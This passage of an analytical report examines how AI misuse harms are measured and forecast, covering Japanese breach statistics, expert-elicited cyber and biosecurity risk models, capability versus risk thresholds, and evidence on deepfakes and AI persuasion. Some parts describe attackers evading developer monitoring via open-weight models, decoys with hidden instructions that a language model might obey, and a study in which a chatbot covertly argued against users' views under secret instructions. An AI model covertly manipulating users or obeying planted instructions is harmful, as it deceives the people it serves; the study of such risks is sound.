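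The cause of the jump is much less clear. In *Double Trouble* (2026), Nippon.com describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but Xinhua reported the same surge without mentioning AI. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but it fits other explanations too. A breach report shows that somebody got in, but the victim often cannot tell whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent ran the commands.

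Part of the rise may come from companies sharing suppliers. Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to break-ins through contractors. If a break-in at one contractor exposes the data of 50 clients and each client files a report, a single attack adds 50 to the count. Publicity could also raise the count, because companies that read about breaches check their own systems and find old ones. Companies report a breach when they discover it, so a July break-in can appear in October's figures.

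The Turkish news site Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) counts 193 cyber incidents reported at Japanese companies in October, up 138 per cent on September, and cites experts who link this year's increase to AI. The October total is less than a quarter of what the regulator received in half the month, so the two counts must use different definitions. Both rose steeply, which supports the view that something real happened, but Haberler's count rose by a factor of 2.4 and the regulator's by a factor of five.

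The number of reports is also a weak guide to the damage. Six of the 2,094 incidents (0.3 per cent) each exposed the data of more than 10 million people, so together they account for at least 60 million of the 260 million records exposed. That total counts many people more than once. The figures exclude banks and telecommunications companies, which attackers have good reasons to target.

If reporting forms required companies to give the date of the break-in, how the attacker got in and any supplier involved, the regulator could merge reports that share a cause and separate new attacks from old ones. It would still be hard to show that an attacker used AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary hacking scripts are also fast. Researchers could learn more from decoy systems containing hidden instructions that a language model might obey and a human attacker would ignore.

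Forecasters need to know which tools the attackers used, even though a company can decide whether to install its updates without that information. Without attribution, nobody can learn how much harm follows when a given capability spreads, so forecasts will not improve.

### Surveys and field studies

Surveys are slow, but they can correct the faster counts. Suppose a survey of randomly chosen companies finds that only one break-in in four led to a report. An analyst could then multiply the regulator's monthly figure by four, revising that factor only when reporting habits changed. But a survey cannot show what role AI played, because the companies surveyed know no more about their attackers than the companies that file reports.

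Field studies can isolate the effect of AI by comparing people who have it with people who do not, as Active Site did in its biology trial. Such a study can show whether a capability helps people do harm, but by the time the results are out, people are using other models.

Research on some everyday harms is no further along. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for measuring how often AI-generated abuse images harm children, and for testing chatbots' effects on mental health in real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in medicine. Both technologies reached the public before anyone had set up a way to measure the harm.

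### Models that run where nobody is watching

The largest blind spot is the private use of open-weight models, which their developers cannot log. Some people run these models on computers rented from a hosting company. The company may see unusual activity, but it often has no duty to look for it, and customers can switch to another company. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues find that open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents, and they want tools that could trace harmful activity to a particular model.

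This blind spot can make the data misleading as well as incomplete:

recorded misuse = actual misuse × share on monitored models × share that monitors detect

Suppose misuse grows by half in a year, while the share of it that occurs on monitored models falls from 80 to 40 per cent because attackers move to open-weight models. If developers still detect the same fraction of misuse on monitored models, recorded misuse falls by a quarter. A developer could then publish accurate figures that show a decline in a year when the danger grew. Such a shift is likely, because better detection gives attackers more reason to leave.

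The remaining evidence comes from the targets, in logs of failed attacks, decoy systems and breach reports. These sources resemble tide gauges more than deep-water sensors because they measure the danger where it arrives, and local defences affect every reading. A country that reports few breaches may have good security, few attackers or companies that didn't notice they were breached.

### Developers reporting on themselves

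Closed models pose a different problem because the company holding the data has a stake in what they show. A long list of misuse cases may bring lawsuits, new rules and worried customers, but a dramatic case can also advertise the company's vigilance or strengthen its argument for restricting a competitor. Readers therefore cannot assume that developers understate misuse.

If PEER's account is right, the 2021 outage suggests that public agencies feel similar pressure. Tsunami data are better protected against it because the readings are public. GeoNet's *DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunami)* provides all the water-height data received from New Zealand's network and marks the stations that are out of service, so anyone can check a forecast or see when a buoy has stopped reporting. AI developers cannot publish their users' conversations this way, but they could let outside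 auditors examine samples, publish totals under a shared definition, and disclose when their monitoring was not working. Auditors would still need enough access to find cases that the company had missed or left out.

### Whether the data can arrive in time

The best argument for AI incident data is that governments have months to use them. Japan's figures became public after about two weeks. That delay would make a tsunami warning useless, but it is short compared with the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tests. Incomplete data can also be useful. If a regulator always receives reports of a quarter of cases, a fivefold rise in reports still means a fivefold rise in cases. Attackers who succeed against Japanese companies will probably try the same methods elsewhere, so other governments could use Japan's count as an early warning, much as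 Hawaii uses a reading from near Kamchatka, provided that the countries involved share data and use similar definitions.

Those who expect the data always to lag can point out that a DART station measures a wave before it has hurt anyone at the coast, while a breach report usually means that the harm has been done. Delay costs more when the danger is growing quickly:

understatement = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

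Between mid-September and the middle of the October reporting period, about 23 days, Japan's daily rate rose fivefold, equivalent to doubling every ten days. If it had kept rising at that pace, a figure 15 days old would have been too low by a factor of almost three. Growth that fast cannot last long, but a warning is most useful in the first weeks. Victims also take time to discover a break-in, which adds to the delay.

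Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the type of harm. Cyberattacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so defenders can learn from early cases before the worst ones happen. A regulator could not have known in January that October would be bad, but by the end of October it had good reason to worry about November.

A biological attack might come with no earlier cases to count, so any useful measurement would have to track preparations. The supply of synthetic DNA is a promising thing to monitor, because many routes to building a virus involve buying it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend screening orders worldwide. Screening would alert the authorities to a suspicious order before anyone was hurt, even if the buyer had used a private copy of an open-weight model. As with the ocean network, gaps in coverage would matter a great deal, because a buyer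 refused by one company can try another unless the sellers share what they find.

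## Models that turn capability scores into estimates of harm

An impact model estimates damage from a measured hazard, just as tsunami forecasters' harbour models predict flooding from a measured wave. Counts of AI incidents are too patchy to use as the hazard measurement, so researchers usually start from capability tests and rely on expert judgement for the rest.

The most developed attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one kind of cyberattack. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage with and without AI.

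### The four factors

All nine use the same basic formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 500 attempts, 10 successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year.

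AI could raise any of the four factors. If it multiplies each by between 1 and 2, the total multiplier is between 1 and 16, and the expected loss is between $10 million and $160 million. Modest uncertainty about each one therefore makes the result uncertain by a factor of 16.

The extremes are unlikely, and a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate how unlikely. It draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the four multipliers are independent and every value between 1 and 2 is equally likely, 90% of results fall between about 2.4 and 8.9, and the average result is 5.1. If the four rise and fall together, for instance because one improvement in AI drives them all, the 90% range widens to between 1.2 and 14.5, and the average rises to 6.2. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this correlation by taking all the values in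 a given run from the same expert, so that one person's high guesses stay together.

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps. SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. The risk models assume that an attack fails if any necessary step fails:

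probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The 2 per cent in the example could come from four steps with chances of 50, 40, 20 and 50 per cent. If AI raises the third chance from 20 to 40 per cent, the attack becomes twice as likely to succeed. Perfecting a step that already works 85 per cent of the time would raise the attack's chance of success by less than a fifth. SaferAI does not ask its experts about such steps.

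### From a test score to a probability

No experiment has shown how much an AI model with a given test score would help a ransomware gang, so SaferAI relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists. Nuclear regulators also use this method where they have few accidents to learn from.

A pilot study shows how this works for a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware. They gave the experts a starting estimate of 25 per cent for a group without AI and showed them five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chances if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

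The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else changed, a rise from 25 to 65 per cent would multiply the expected loss by 2.6. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers threw out the answers of two people who had misread the question.

For the full study, SaferAI used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. SaferAI invited 43 experts to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine took part.

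This risk model had ten factors, counting the separate attack steps, and the experts considered each at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set. This procedure is a modified Delphi method, in which the discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach a consensus.

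Human experts did this for only one scenario because repeating it for the other eight would have taken too long. For those, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### What the cyber risk models found

With the best AI models of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI model that could complete every task in both test sets. In some scenarios AI increased the loss mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed, and in others mainly by bringing in more attackers or making each success more damaging. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

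The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. A statistical quirk probably exaggerated the fall. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI fits a curve whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the damage is most likely 2 but could range from 1 to 21, which gives an average of 5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average falls by 60 per cent, to 2. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way. This narrowing may also have lowered their estimates in the scenarios where the loss rose.

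The nine human experts disagreed widely about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. They also disagreed more about quantities when the AI could do harder tasks. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI models, where a warning would matter most.

The experts were not always good judges of their own uncertainty either. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range, which would be 1 for an expert who always did this, varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

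The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 60 per cent lower, the expected loss is about one-sixteenth as large. The human experts' estimates of the total added risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. A few very high guesses raised the human average. No record of actual damage is good enough to show which group was closer.

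The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulated experts were right, because AI models tend to give similar answers to questions on which people differ. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared many AI models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points among the researchers and 4.6 among the models.

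Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps most. But in eight of the nine scenarios, those comparisons also come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they warrant nearly as much caution as the exact figures.

### What the cyber risk models leave out

SaferAI's estimates don't account for defenders responding to AI-assisted attacks with new or better protection, some of it using AI. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, partly supports their view. It finds that the most advanced AI strengthens both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers.

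Figures in a later paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), suggest that ignoring defence could inflate an estimate of harm almost fourfold. The researchers calculated that unrestricted public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's cyber losses. About $50 billion of that would come from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, where they judge AI-based defence to be most advanced. If defenders prevented three quarters of those crimes, the total would fall to $31 billion, and if they prevented all of them, to $18 billion. The researchers chose the values behind the $68 billion themselves to illustrate the method, so the proportions are more informative than the amounts.

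SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities. This assumption is reasonable for an open-weight model, but it overstates the danger of a closed model unless the safeguards are easy to bypass. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor to the formula, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

Attacks that AI carries out alone are harder to fit into the formula, which multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. That works when people's time is the main limit, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people are involved. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the Zero Energy network was $168, so a group with $1 million and access to such a model could pay for about 6,000 runs. In SaferAI's results, the number of attempts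 was never the factor that changed most, because the simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure and to fear the police. Those limits may be weaker for an attacker whose agents need no supervision.

Test scores also cannot be used to estimate the risk from capabilities beyond those needed for the hardest task in each set. Anterola and colleagues report that the best AI models could complete about 93 per cent of Cybench by mid-2026, and they left it out of their method for that reason. SaferAI's risk models do not distinguish between two AI models that have both reached the top of the scale.

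Experts also find it hard to include rare disasters when they estimate an average. One solution is to model a disaster separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the nonprofit research group GovAI, does this for malicious programs that spread by themselves, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. GovAI surveyed a small number of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. When GovAI asked them to assume that a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could build the rare kind of exploit such a worm needs, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

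### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Researchers can use many past cases to estimate the risk of cyberattacks without AI. They have almost no past cases of deliberate epidemics, so estimates of that risk depend even more on judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest survey. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled general forecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

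Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 was therefore 1.5 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

They probably would not have said so if asked directly. A few months later, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters and experts before telling them the results of the Active Site trial. AI models had passed the virology test by then, yet the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. This may be partly because the two groups were different people. The later group may also have thought that a written test is a poor measure of the danger. If so, the trial suggests they were right, because AI gave novices little practical help in it.

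The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also kept the strongest AI models closed and protected them against misuse, and the major economies required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. But the measures depend on nobody releasing an equally capable open-weight model.

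Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. The middle half of the estimates therefore spans a factor of 200, much larger than the fivefold effect of the virology test. Forecasters who had predicted the trial's results well had a lower median, 0.18 per cent, but they disagreed almost as much.

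When 65 of the participants answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers became much narrower. The results may have settled some of the disagreement, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which tends to make estimates converge whether or not they are accurate.

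Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent of those without it. This fivefold uplift moved the median risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Risk rises less than skill if novices account for only part of it. Suppose that their part grows in proportion to their success rate and the rest stays the same. Then

risk multiplier = 1 + novices' share of the risk × (uplift − 1)

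A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent multiplies the risk by 2.3, which implies a share of one third. The same forecasters gave a median of 1.3 per cent for a trial in which half of the participants succeeded, ten times the 5 per cent rate. That implies a similar share, 37 per cent. As a group, the forecasters answered roughly as though a third of the present risk came from people whom better laboratory skills would make dangerous. The rest would come from sources such as laboratory accidents, which the question included, and people who already have the skills.

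### A model of lone attackers

Instead of asking for the yearly risk directly, a researcher can build it up from parts, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for epidemics caused by one person or a very small group. His model for GovAI has six parts:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
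- the share whom practical obstacles or the authorities would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti considers a case in which a trial shows that AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps produce satisfactory plans for an attack. He estimates that this would raise the number of people able to carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises proportionally less, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because he thinks trained biologists are more likely to attempt an attack than most of the newly capable people.

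Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, which were similar but somewhat lower. The table shows these estimates alongside the institute's surveys, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets where the researchers give them.

| Estimate | AI capability assumed | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Matches the best virology team on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
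| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Makes novices five times as successful in a laboratory trial | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Enables 10% more graduates to make a virus and helps plan attacks | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |

Righetti's figures cover only lone attackers, while the surveys cover epidemics that people cause in any way, so his estimate without AI should be lower, and it is. A third of the surveys' 0.3 per cent would be 0.1 per cent, which is what his reviewers estimated for lone attackers. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies are not independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped Righetti run a forecasting survey.

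Righetti's ranges for the risk with and without AI are wide and overlap. With AI, his upper estimate is nearly 90 times the lower one. The sevenfold increase in risk is probably better known than either risk. The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, so errors in them cancel out when one risk is divided by the other. The increase depends mainly on how many people gain the ability and how many of them would use it, although the second number is a guess about motives.

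It is also unclear whether breaking a risk into parts improves the estimate. A comment under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that experts would do better if researchers described an AI model's abilities and asked for the yearly risk directly. Errors can compound over a long chain of questions. But a single answer doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so when two people disagree, nobody can tell whether they assumed different numbers of attackers or deaths. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism used similar models and still reached vastly different conclusions.

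Some researchers think it is too early to put a number on biological risk. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin for a defensible figure. Existing tests mostly measure whether AI can supply information, while several later stages of an attack depend on physical work and practised skill. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes the same criticism of developers' tests. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting the information right and a 1 per cent chance of managing the practical work, the overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent, and perfect information would raise it only to 1 per cent. An estimate of how much AI adds to the risk therefore depends heavily on stages that hardly anyone has tested.

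### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Most developers tie their safety measures to capability thresholds. A risk threshold would instead set a limit on harm, such as a maximum probability of a disaster or a maximum expected loss each year. SaferAI and several other research groups want risk thresholds to replace capability thresholds or at least to justify them.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that ability is only the source of the danger. They compare AI with aviation, where US regulators require the failures most likely to bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a limit lets a manufacturer show whether a safety measure is good enough. A developer that adds safeguards after an AI model crosses a capability threshold cannot show this, because it never estimated the risk that the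 safeguards were meant to reduce.

Capability thresholds are also hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyberattacks. The startup Magic set one at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta described outcomes, such as widespread losses from automated fraud, and Nvidia mentioned cyber risk but set no threshold. Google's threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the company needs an estimate of harm to apply it.

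In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's High threshold, so the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least as good at attacking simulated networks, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic limited access to the model anyway. A common limit on expected harm would have applied to both models.

The main objection to these models is false precision. Regulators can check whether a manufacturer meets a flight-safety limit because aircraft fly millions of hours and engineers can test parts until they fail. The figures for AI have no comparable record or tests behind them. Righetti estimates that the capability he describes would cause about 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI defines harm as severe. His reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, worth some $50 billion at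 the same rate, so whether the harm counts as severe depends on whose figures a developer uses. Righetti's 90 per cent range for total yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, or about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same rate.

A developer could choose the figures that suit it, and a committee might trust a precise-looking number more than an honest description of the disagreement. Righetti reports that many terrorism-risk specialists recommend "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines numbers with qualitative judgement, because terrorist attacks are relatively rare. He adds that simple models and a representative range of expert opinion can improve such estimates.

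Supporters of risk models can reply that a capability threshold does not avoid these uncertainties. Anyone who decides that an ability calls for safeguards has judged how much harm it could do, but has not written that judgement down. Publishing the numbers lets others find the step at which they disagree. This is a good argument for building risk models, even with poor inputs, but a weaker one for letting the estimated total harm decide whether a company may release an AI model.

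The choice of limit can also matter more than the estimate of harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from March 2026, puts yearly global losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. California law counts more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, and Anterola and colleagues borrow that amount as a rough limit for the yearly harm that an AI model adds. Because $1 billion is 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, almost any AI model that was useful to criminals would exceed the limit. Reaching OpenAI's limit of $100 billion would require losses to rise by 20 per cent, or by 10 to 100 per cent across GovAI's range.

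Anterola and colleagues propose a compromise. They use the estimate of harm to explain why an ability matters and how tightly a developer should restrict access, but their proposed trigger is a capability threshold. A developer would have to add safeguards once its AI model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, under fixed conditions. The rule requires a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, and a single success is enough to meet it. An outside tester could check this in days, and the trigger would still apply even if the estimate of harm were wrong. However, the trigger doesn't measure how much harm to expect, so a government would still need a risk model to decide how much to spend on defences.

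For now, these risk models are probably most useful for showing what to measure next. Breach reports and insurance claims could replace guesses about the number and cost of attacks, and audits could establish how often attackers get past safeguards.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues also value numerical estimates because events can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly change, the model needs revising. Smaller errors are much harder to catch. GovAI concludes that cybercrime data are too incomplete to directly reveal gradual increases due to AI. AI could therefore be adding $100 billion a year to global losses, enough to count as severe by OpenAI's definition, without the rise showing clearly in the statistics.

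## How forecasts of AI harm have compared with events

The numerical risk models are too new for anyone to have checked them against several years of harm. Warnings without numbers go back further, and they have overestimated some harms and underestimated others. Some forecasters expected AI to disrupt elections years before anyone could measure such an effect. Forecasters paid less attention to AI-generated sexual images, which harmed people from the start.

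### GPT-2 in 2019

In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only its smallest version. VentureBeat reported that the company was worried people would misuse the larger ones. OpenAI published a medium version in May and a large one in August, when it wrote that malicious use of the large version could still change its plans. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

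When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code written for the purpose and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model had the ability OpenAI feared by training versions of it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The forecast failed because hardly anyone with a motive to misuse the model seems to have adopted it. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, so its finding is better evidence against widespread misuse than against a few isolated cases.

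The staged release probably did little to keep misuse low. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the medium version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the large version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, so most of the ability was public by August 2019. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, several outside researchers copied the model in whole or part, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. If the restriction had been preventing widespread misuse, that misuse should have appeared after it ended that November.

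Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, found no evidence that any language model had been used to persuade voters on a large scale. Their article, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes LLaMA, which Meta released openly in 2023, in that finding.

Something close to what OpenAI warned of in 2019 did eventually happen. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them. The warning was right about the kind of misuse, but this case came more than seven years later and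 involved a much better model. OpenAI never said when it expected the misuse, so the warning can't be judged on timing.

Even at the time, some researchers thought OpenAI had overdone it. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed to create precedents for handling risky research.

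### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* ranked misinformation as the world's biggest risk for the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. The forum expected AI to increase the danger and warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes".

Narayanan and Kapoor examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED recorded in the 2024 elections. In 39, nobody intended to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a forger could have made something similar without AI for at most a few hundred dollars. Fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI fakes in an American count and over 20 times as common in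 Bangladesh.

The most notorious AI fake of the 2024 US election campaign was a phone message that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. According to PolitiFact, it took 20 minutes to make and cost $1. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the campaign's largest falsehoods, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

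This forecast failed at a later step in the chain. Anyone who wanted the tools could get them, but disruption did not follow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that disinformation campaigns depend on distribution, which AI does not make cheaper, and that most people who consume false stories already agree with them. They predicted this in 2023, which counts in their favour. But they were judging their own prediction, and they used a list of publicly known cases, which would not include a successful covert operation.

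*Generative Propaganda* (2025) points to a different restraint on deception. It found that political consultants and influencers tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate, because hidden fakes could bring lawsuits and embarrassment. If that is the main restraint, deception could grow quickly wherever the legal risk is low, though the distribution argument implies that this deception would still have little effect.

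The number of AI-made political ads rose sharply in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 in May and at least 164 by early September. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting such ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That puts the 2024 figure at roughly $60,000, so a forecast of campaigns' AI use based on 2024 would have been far too low.

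Even these counts are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers identify AI ads by looking for disclaimers, news reports and visible traces of AI, but over 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

The AI-generated ads do not seem to have decided the elections. About 90 per cent of them came from Republican-affiliated groups, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concludes that the ads did not change how people voted. The election results are weak evidence for this, because a party can lose despite ads that helped it, and nobody can observe how the elections would have gone without the ads.

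### Persuasion in experiments and in daily use

Experiments can isolate AI's persuasive effect, which is hard to see in election results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people could change a stranger's view on a British policy issue in a text conversation. The people included debating champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also raised over three times as much real money for charity as canvassers did.

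Much of the models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods.

A test like this uses a willing partner and a conversation of about 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion without a willing partner. They built a chatbot with the usual features, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single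 openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The covert effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent range from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

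Velez and colleagues put the gap down mainly to missed opportunities. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60 per cent by the end. But lack of exposure accounts for only part of the difference. If the chatbot had no effect on the 40 per cent who never met the argument, then

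effect on those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument, even when it reaches its target.

The comparison also uses the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, when the effect was largest. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain.

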